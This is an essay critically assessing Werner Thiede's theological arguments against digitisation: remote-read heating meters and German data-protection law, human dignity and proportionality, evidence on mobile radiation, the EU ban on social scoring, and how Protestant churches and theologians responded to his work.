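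Thiede is less convincing on what people want. He tells Rath-Sangkhakorn that the majority has no wish to become machine-people under constant surveillance, but also that the masses are asleep, largely manipulated and "bribed" by the magic of the latest technology. If disliking a device supports his view and liking it is a sign of manipulation, no preference could count against him. Compulsion is easier to establish, because one can check whether people can still use a staffed counter instead.

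### Measured against the machine

Thiede bases human dignity on the biblical teaching that humans are made in the image of God (*Gottebenbildlichkeit*). In the broadcast, he says that everything now aims at "machine-likeness" (*Maschinen-Ebenbildlichkeit*) instead, and that people must function, keep up with the pace of their devices and make no mistakes. Supported by a paper from the Evangelisch-Lutherische Kirche in Bayern (2015), he counters this pressure with the doctrine of justification, which frees people from having to earn their worth by performing.

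Working conditions at Amazon's warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg, give the complaint some support. Workers there carry scanners that record how fast each person works, minute by minute. The data protection authority of Lower Saxony prohibited the continuous recording, but an administrative court sided with Amazon in February 2023. The workers are free to leave, and their dignity before God doesn't depend on their speed, but they have lost the freedom to work slowly for a quarter of an hour without anyone noticing. People can object to that loss just as strongly on secular grounds as on religious ones.

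By 2019 Thiede's main target had become the cyborg, which is part human and part machine. In the lecture, Thiede argues that anyone who hopes for ever more perfect cyborgs is devaluing people as they are. He says that neither natural defects nor sin reduces the dignity people have as God's image. This is a good reply to someone who thinks people must be upgraded before they deserve respect, but it is no objection to a deaf person who wants a cochlear implant, since she can want to hear better without thinking less of deaf people. Thiede's doctrine even supports her, because it implies that the implant wouldn't change her worth.

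### The meter in the flat

Thiede often returns to meters that report by radio, and they make a good test because the rules are precise. In a German apartment block with central heating, the landlord divides the heating bill using small devices on the radiators. Someone used to come in once a year to read them.

The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Datenverarbeitung im Zusammenhang mit funkbasierten Zählern* (2024), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, describes the new system, in which the device on the radiator sends its reading by radio to a box in the stairwell or cellar, which passes it over the internet to the billing company. In some buildings, an employee walks or drives past with a receiver instead. Nobody has to enter the flat, and residents who see what they use during the year are supposed to save energy. Besides the consumption figures, the signal can carry the device's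 number, its battery level and fault reports.

How much this reveals depends on what the meter measures and how often somebody collects the readings. For heating, the billing company may normally collect them once a month, to give residents the monthly information the law requires. According to the metering company Techem's leaflet for tenants, *Mieterinformation zu Fernablesung und Datenschutz*, only month-end and year-end values and the device's status reach the company's data centre. From these, an employee might guess that a flat was empty in February. Smart electricity meters can reveal far more because in some cases suppliers may obtain a value for every quarter of an hour, or about 35,000 a year. Such a record can show when people get up and when they go away.

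Thiede lists electricity, water and heating meters together, which makes the heating meter look worse than it is. *Die Immobilienanalyse*, published by EBZ Business School, a college for the housing industry, flatly denies that such digital devices threaten privacy or the inviolability of the home. The data protection authorities are more careful than either. They see a greater risk that outsiders could monitor how people live, because the meters can often process more data than a bill requires, and they insist on encryption to limit that risk.

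Residents can hardly ever refuse. The Datenschutzkonferenz finds no right to object for heating, hot water or electricity. For electricity, the resident may at most choose another metering company, and the landlord gets to choose first. Cold water is different because no federal rule covers it. In Berlin, the public water company needs the resident's consent, and some authorities elsewhere accept frequent radio readings if the customer has a contractual right to object.

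The duty to install remotely readable heating meters comes from the European Union. Germany has required them for new installations since December 2021, and under the *Heizkostenverordnung*, the ordinance on heating costs, landlords must replace or upgrade meters that cannot be read remotely by 31 December 2026. There are exceptions for technical obstacles and undue hardship. Teckbote's *Heizung und Warmwasser* (2026), a local newspaper article, reminded landlords of the deadline in November. Haus & Grund's *Heizkostenabrechnung*, a landlords' association leaflet, warns that tenants may cut the bill by 3 percent if the landlord misses it. But a tenant who distrusts radio has no right to demand that the landlord keep the old meters in breach of this duty.

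Elektrosmog-Report's *Kein Zwang zur Datenfreigabe* (2017) summarises an article in which Thiede feared that new laws might legalise "pressures to accept" radio technology. Four years later the heating ordinance legalised such pressure on landlords. Tenants already had to tolerate the installation of radio-based heating meters under a 2011 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice.

He also complained that no democratic vote had taken place. Yet the appeal that he and seven other professors signed, printed with the summary, gives 23 June 2016 as the date the Bundestag passed the law on smart electricity meters. He presumably meant that nobody had asked the people affected. A survey reported in *Zwangseinbau intelligenter Stromzähler* (2015) found that 60 percent of Germans opposed compulsory installation, though LichtBlick, the company that commissioned it, sells energy and has an interest in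 the matter.

The benefit is still uncertain. In March 2026 the federal government, answering questions from the AfD, a right-wing opposition party, said it lacked the systematic data to put a figure on the costs to tenants (Bundesregierung, *Verpflichtende Einführung fernablesbarer Verbrauchserfassung*, 2026). The next, fuller evaluation is due from the end of 2026, by which time the old meters should already be gone. Many residents will prefer a monthly heating figure to a yearly visit from a stranger, but Thiede objects that they were not allowed to refuse the change.

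### Rights that cannot be offset

Defenders of such measures usually say that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2015 Thiede doubted whether the two can be weighed against each other. By 2019 he rejected the comparison as ethically wrong. He argued that the risks include the loss of basic rights, which cannot be traded away.

German law supports Thiede's view of one right, human dignity. Article 1 of the constitution, the Basic Law, makes it inviolable, and no majority can amend that principle away. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save a larger number of people on the ground.

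Most other basic rights work differently. Parliament may restrict them if the restriction is proportionate, which the courts test in steps. The measure must serve a legitimate aim and help to achieve it, and there must be no milder means that would work equally well. Finally, the burden must be reasonable when weighed against what the measure achieves. Thiede rejects this kind of weighing, but without it the state could hardly quarantine a patient with a dangerous infection or search a murderer's flat.

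Thiede could reply that digitisation threatens dignity itself. The court partly supported this argument in 2004, when it ruled that police who bug a home must stay out of the "core area" of private life, such as an intimate conversation between spouses, however serious the crime. But a monthly radiator reading is far outside that core.

A better reply is that small losses add up. Each new database may pass the proportionality test on its own, but together they may leave a person with no unobserved life. The court accepted this concern in its 2010 judgment on the storage of telephone and internet data. It held that the state may not record everything citizens do with their freedom, and that legislators must consider existing data collections. The judgment gives Thiede a reason to count the heating meter among these losses, even though it is harmless by itself.

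Thiede can also use the test instead of rejecting it. The 2017 appeal calls for wired alternatives wherever the law makes digital meters unavoidable, and a court could consider the argument that these are a milder means. The argument is probably stronger for one electricity meter in the cellar than for forty radiators in an old building, where cabling would be expensive.

Neither reply applies very far to the relationship between users and technology companies, because basic rights bind the state first and private firms only indirectly. A user who gives an app her location in return for a weather forecast has made a trade, and Thiede would need to show that she had no right to make it or had no real choice.

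Thiede also worries that the protection of dignity is weakening. He cites a 2003 legal commentary that no longer treated Article 1 as a moral value prior to all law, and he concludes that dignity is ultimately a matter of faith. But a commentary does not change the constitution, and the court's airliner judgment came three years later.

### Radiation and consent

Thiede complains that mobile radiation damages health and that people never agreed to it. In the interview with Rath-Sangkhakorn, he suggests that 5G may expose people to a hundred times as much radiation because it carries data a hundred times faster. That doesn't follow, because a transmitter can send more data by using a wider band of frequencies or aiming its signal better, without a matching increase in power. He adds that nobody has proved 5G harmless. But no study can prove any technology harmless, and a sensible precautionary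 rule has to take into account how strong the evidence of harm is.

The World Health Organization commissioned a series of reviews of that evidence. Karipidis and colleagues (2024) examined studies of people and concluded, with moderate certainty, that mobile phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain tumours, even over ten years or more. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments with volunteers, including people who describe themselves as electrosensitive, and found that the volunteers could not tell better than chance whether a field was switched on. The symptoms electrosensitive people report may be real and severe, but the experiments suggest that the radiation does not cause them.

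The animal studies are less comforting. Mevissen and colleagues (2025) had high certainty in the evidence that radio waves caused one type of brain tumour and one type of heart tumour in male rats. Much of that evidence comes from an American experiment that exposed the rats' whole bodies for about nine hours a day, at levels far above the limits for the public. Critics led by the toxicologist Ronald Melnick argued in 2025 that the WHO reviews had serious flaws and give no assurance of safety. This is reason for more research, but none of it supports the physician Karl Hecht's prediction, quoted by Thiede, of a "gentle grilling" of life on earth.

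Consent is a separate matter from harm. A stranger who sits quietly in someone's living room does no harm but still has no right to be there. The seventh point of the appeal in Elektrosmog-Report is that others should respect people's worries about their own living space, whatever the state of the science. This is Thiede's best argument on the subject, because it would hold even if every review had found no harm.

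An individual veto works only for equipment inside the home. A radio mast serves thousands of people, and if each of them had a veto, one objector could cut off everyone else's phone service. A community has to decide such things together, with safety limits to protect the minority. A veto over a meter in a bedroom can work, provided that the objector pays for the alternative and the neighbours lose nothing.

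### Social scoring in Europe

In 2019 Thiede warned that China was preparing a credit rating for every area of life. He argued that Europeans were wrong to think this could not happen in Europe, citing China's drive for influence and the rule that whatever can be made will be made.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as governments. An insurer, for example, may not use someone's unrelated spending habits to set the price of life insurance. Ordinary credit checks remain legal. China itself has a patchwork of blacklists, business ratings and local trials. It has never built the single nationwide score for citizens that many Western reports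 described.

The ban is a direct counterexample to Thiede's rule, because the law forbids European engineers to build a system that they could build. The ban may fail in practice, and in 2023 Thiede was already asking who would enforce the planned rules on AI. But the possibility that people will break the law doesn't make the development unstoppable.

His warning holds up better when applied to narrower scoring systems, which can arise without Chinese influence. At the time of his lecture, the Dutch tax authority was using a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for inspection, and one of the model's indicators was whether the claimant had Dutch citizenship. Officials wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud and demanded ruinous repayments, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

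## How churches, theologians and secular reviewers responded

The library record for *Die digitalisierte Freiheit* links to one review, from 2014, but lists the reviewer only as "Ch G" and doesn't name the journal or indicate whether the reviewer liked the book. A search for the title found no other reviews in the church or secular press, though it could easily have missed a short notice in a church weekly or on a review site such as socialnet.

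Two reviews of Thiede's other writings are of limited use here, but the churches' statements on digitisation are more useful because they show which parts of his argument other Protestants shared.

### Reviews of Thiede's other books

Erich Heindl, a retired dermatologist who has written several philosophical books, reviewed *Mythos Mobilfunk* in the April 2013 issue of the EZW's *Materialdienst*. He raised no objections, praised Thiede's "great competence" and "unbelievable diligence", and noted the book's almost one thousand footnotes. He also recommended it as social criticism.

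Heindl also argued against official limits on radiation exposure. He wrote that millions of interlinked metabolic processes take place in the body every second, while people can think only in straight lines from cause to effect. He concluded that nobody can foresee radiation's effects and that the limits are mere opinions. But researchers can set a limit without tracing every reaction in the body, by comparing people or animals who were exposed with others who were not. Heindl applied the same argument to medicines and drinking water, and a doctor who accepted it would have little basis for prescribing an antibiotic. He didn't apply the argument consistently, because at the end of the review he called for reducing mobile telephony's excesses to a tolerable level, and somebody would have to define that level.

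Heindl wrote that the network operators had built mobile telephony up into a kind of myth, but only a "pseudo-myth", because real myths also point beyond the world. Thiede similarly treats faith in progress as both like a religion and short of one when he calls it a substitute religion. Heindl went further and described mobile telephony as one of the most effective instruments of a materialist, atheist worldview. That is hard to reconcile with how believers use their phones. In a reader for its 2014 synod, the EKD pointed people to a digital Bible and to midday prayers on Twitter.

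The praise is Heindl's own and not a verdict of the EZW, whose editors state in the imprint that articles don't necessarily reflect the publisher's opinion. Heindl lived just outside Regensburg, where Thiede was based by 2015, but it is unclear whether they knew each other.

The second reviewer, the theologian Hans Schwarz, also has ties to Regensburg, where he taught at the university. Schwarz (2023) reviewed Thiede's booklet *Digitalisierung als Weltanschauung* four years after it came out, in the environmental medicine journal *Umwelt – Medizin – Gesellschaft*. The university's repository lists the review but doesn't give access to the text, so it can't be used as evidence for or against Thiede. The choice of journal suggests that Thiede's later work found readers among people worried about radiation, who had their own reasons to welcome it.

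### People who are simply not religious

A more serious challenge to Thiede's thesis appeared in the same issue of *Materialdienst* as Heindl's review, although its author wasn't writing about Thiede. Matthias Petzoldt, a Leipzig theologian who had chaired the EZW's board of trustees until 2012, criticized the "new atheists" for turning science into a worldview and preaching it with missionary zeal, and Thiede would have agreed. But Petzoldt also warned theologians against claiming that everyone is religious at heart, and asked whether some people might be non-religious.

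His evidence came mostly from eastern Germany. At the turn of the millennium, an interviewer at Leipzig's main station asked young people whether they were religious or atheist, and they said they were neither, just normal. In a 2008 Bertelsmann Foundation survey, nearly half of the eastern German respondents said they weren't religious, had no interest in religious questions and weren't open to them.

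Thiede assumes that people who stop trusting God come to trust something else in the same way. Petzoldt accepted that science and the economy have taken over some of religion's social functions, such as forming values and helping people cope with misfortune. Thiede sees the result as a new religion, but Petzoldt called it an absence of religion. Following the theologian Paul Tillich, he allowed that militant atheists may have an unconditional, and therefore ultimately religious, concern. The same may be true of engineers who hope to upload their minds, but it is much less likely to be true of a teenager who spends all day on her phone without asking what it is for.

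### The official Protestant line

Thiede's own regional church had taken a more welcoming approach before his book came out. In 2012 it published an internet strategy titled "Using the Net Sensibly". The theologian Gerald Kretzschmar thinks this was probably the first overall plan by any German regional church for dealing with digital change.

In November 2014, the EKD's synod met in Dresden and unanimously adopted ten theses. It was confident that Christians can freely shape digital change, and based this on Luther's teaching that all baptised people are priests. The synod thought a network, in which everyone can send as well as receive, offered a new way to put that teaching into practice. It also promised to support congregations that exist only online.

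The synod shared many of Thiede's fears. It warned that companies and states now hold so much data that they can monitor, manipulate and exploit people. It called for limits on data collection, and urged Germany and the European Union to provide digital infrastructure that protects basic rights. It also asked how people can remember the past online without denying anyone forgiveness and a new start. But the synod and Thiede disagreed over what to do. In the last of its eight practical requests, the synod asked the EKD's council to press the federal government to expand the network and give everyone fair access. It didn't say whether it meant cable or radio. Thiede has called for wired alternatives, so he might have accepted cable.

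The reader gives Thiede's suspicions some support. In its opening article, the journalist Felicitas Kock reported that driverless cars were due in Germany by 2020, though German motorists still had to drive that year. She concluded that life outside the digital world would no longer be conceivable. If so, Christians have less room to shape the change than the synod thought. But Kock also took the fear of constant surveillance seriously, and the editors were wary of excessive hope. Their list of prejudices about the internet includes both the claim that it makes people stupid and the claim that it topples dictatorships.

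The closest official counterpart to Thiede's thesis is *Das Netz als sozialer Raum* ("The Net as a Social Space"), a May 2015 discussion paper by the Evangelisch-Lutherische Kirche in Bayern. In an article of the same name, the media ethicist Alexander Filipović (2015) wrote that the church wanted to make a Christian perspective visible and start a debate about ethics. The discussion paper rejects the "mystification of technology" and the claim, which it attributes to large internet companies, that technology can solve the world's problems and perfect people's lives. Like Thiede, it argues from the doctrine of justification, and it concludes that Christians should criticise every system that promises redemption, because such a system may become totalitarian.

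In his broadcast that July, Thiede quoted the paper accurately, at length and with approval, but he left out its statements that media are "instruments of freedom" and that the new freedoms are unquestionably worth having. He also quoted its warning that constant availability and nonstop use of online media can cause stress and exhaustion, then went straight on to mobile radiation, which the quoted passage doesn't mention. A listener could easily have concluded that the church shared both worries.

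The Bavarian authors also recalled that churches once controlled their members through exclusion and public shaming. Even in a village without computers, people could watch one another closely, and the pastor was often among those watching. This complicates the claim that digital technology has narrowed freedom, because the claim depends on what the present is compared with. A gay teenager in such a village, for example, might have gained more freedom from an anonymous internet forum than she lost to the company that ran it.

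### Thiede's complaint against church and theology

In his 2019 lecture, Thiede criticized the EKD for words about God's guidance that he took as a sign of digital civil religion. Those words match the first of the synod's theses. They don't support his charge, because the synod was professing trust in God, not in technology. The synod also said it didn't know exactly what digital change would bring, which a believer in inevitable progress would be unlikely to say.

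The church's conduct gives Thiede better grounds for complaint. The EKD called for limits on data collection but, in the same reader, pointed people to a Protestant page on Facebook, whose business depends on collecting data. The reader's editors knew about the problem and warned in the glossary that WhatsApp reads users' address books and so collects information about people who have never used the service. A congregation that organises its youth group on WhatsApp is therefore also deciding for people outside the group whether WhatsApp gets their information.

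The argument for the church's position is that it has to speak where people are. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm (2021), then Bavaria's bishop and chair of the EKD's council, admitted in a lecture that the internet is so full of information that the church struggles to be heard there. But he also saw a chance to reach people easily, and expected a digital church to depend less on the dignity of office and more on the ability to communicate. This argument should matter to a Lutheran, because if true freedom is God's gift and people learn of it by hearing the gospel, a church that stays offline keeps some of them from learning of it. During the lockdown of spring 2020, many congregations could hold services only online. Thiede's own broadcast against "idolising" the digital is available as a web document, which ends with a link to the programme's Facebook page.

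Thiede has criticised academic theologians mainly in two long surveys for the journal *Theologische Rundschau*. The first, in 2020, covered more than sixty books critical of digitisation, including dystopian novels and works on medicine, and dealt with theology last. He complained that theological critics often ask outdated questions, which are usually also misdirected or poorly formulated. The 86-page continuation, *Riskante digitale Transformation* ("Risky Digital Transformation", 2022), covers theology and religious studies in its second part, where he found that some authors treat the subject "more or less uncritically".

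Thiede and his opponents disagree about whether digitisation deserves more criticism than it gets. Being uncritical of it is a fault only if it does, whereas asking poor critical questions is a fault either way. A theologian who studies online worship and decides that it helps people pray may have examined it as carefully as Thiede did.

Thiede was himself part of this debate. He assessed other people's books over more than 140 pages in the two surveys. In 2019 he also reviewed *Trojanische Pferde unserer Zeit* ("Trojan Horses of Our Time"), a collection of critical essays on digitisation by the philosopher Eduard Kaeser, for *Theologische Literaturzeitung*, a leading review journal. Church institutions gave him space as well. The EZW's journal printed *Die "Digitalisierung aller Dinge" als totalitäre Gefahr* a year after Heindl's review, and the church media organisation that produced the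 EKD's reader also edited his 2015 broadcast. The Protestant academy in Wittenberg put his 2023 essay on its website. These editors did not necessarily agree with him, but they evidently thought his case deserved a hearing.

### Later theology

The EKD has not changed its approach. In 2021 it published *Freiheit digital* ("Freedom Digital"), a memorandum of more than 240 pages on the ethics of digitisation, arranged by the Ten Commandments. Björn Raddatz (2021), in *Freiheit mit Geboten* ("Freedom with Commandments"), introduced it to listeners in the radio slot that Thiede had used six years earlier, and described digitisation as a change that brings opportunities. The memorandum's title is close to that of Thiede's book, though there is no sign that the EKD had him in mind. The commandments suit the subject rather well because they cover Thiede's theme, the worship of other gods, as well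 as stealing and lying, which people can do online without making a religion of technology.

Academic theologians have also put freedom at the centre, though not always in Thiede's sense. Rainer Gottschalg (2024), in *Freiheit als Leitkategorie der "Digital Theologies"* ("Freedom as the Guiding Category of 'Digital Theologies'"), asks whether digital change alters the conditions under which people can meaningfully ask about God. He proposes a theory of freedom as the link between theological and technological ways of thinking, whereas Thiede wants to know how much freedom technology leaves people. Gottschalg doesn't mention Thiede in his summary of the article, though he may still have read him. Whether *Die digitalisierte Freiheit* has influenced this newer work is unknown.

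Frederike van Oorschot comes closer to disagreeing directly with Thiede in *Wo »digital« Kirche sein?* ("Where to Be Church 'Digitally'?"). Drawing on the theologian Christian Walti, she treats technology as an "interaction partner" in worship. When a minister raises a microphone, or participants put together the intercessions online, the equipment helps shape the service. She and Thiede therefore agree that technology is not a neutral tool. This alarms Thiede, but van Oorschot sees it as a reason to look closely at each service, which could show that the technology helped people pray better.
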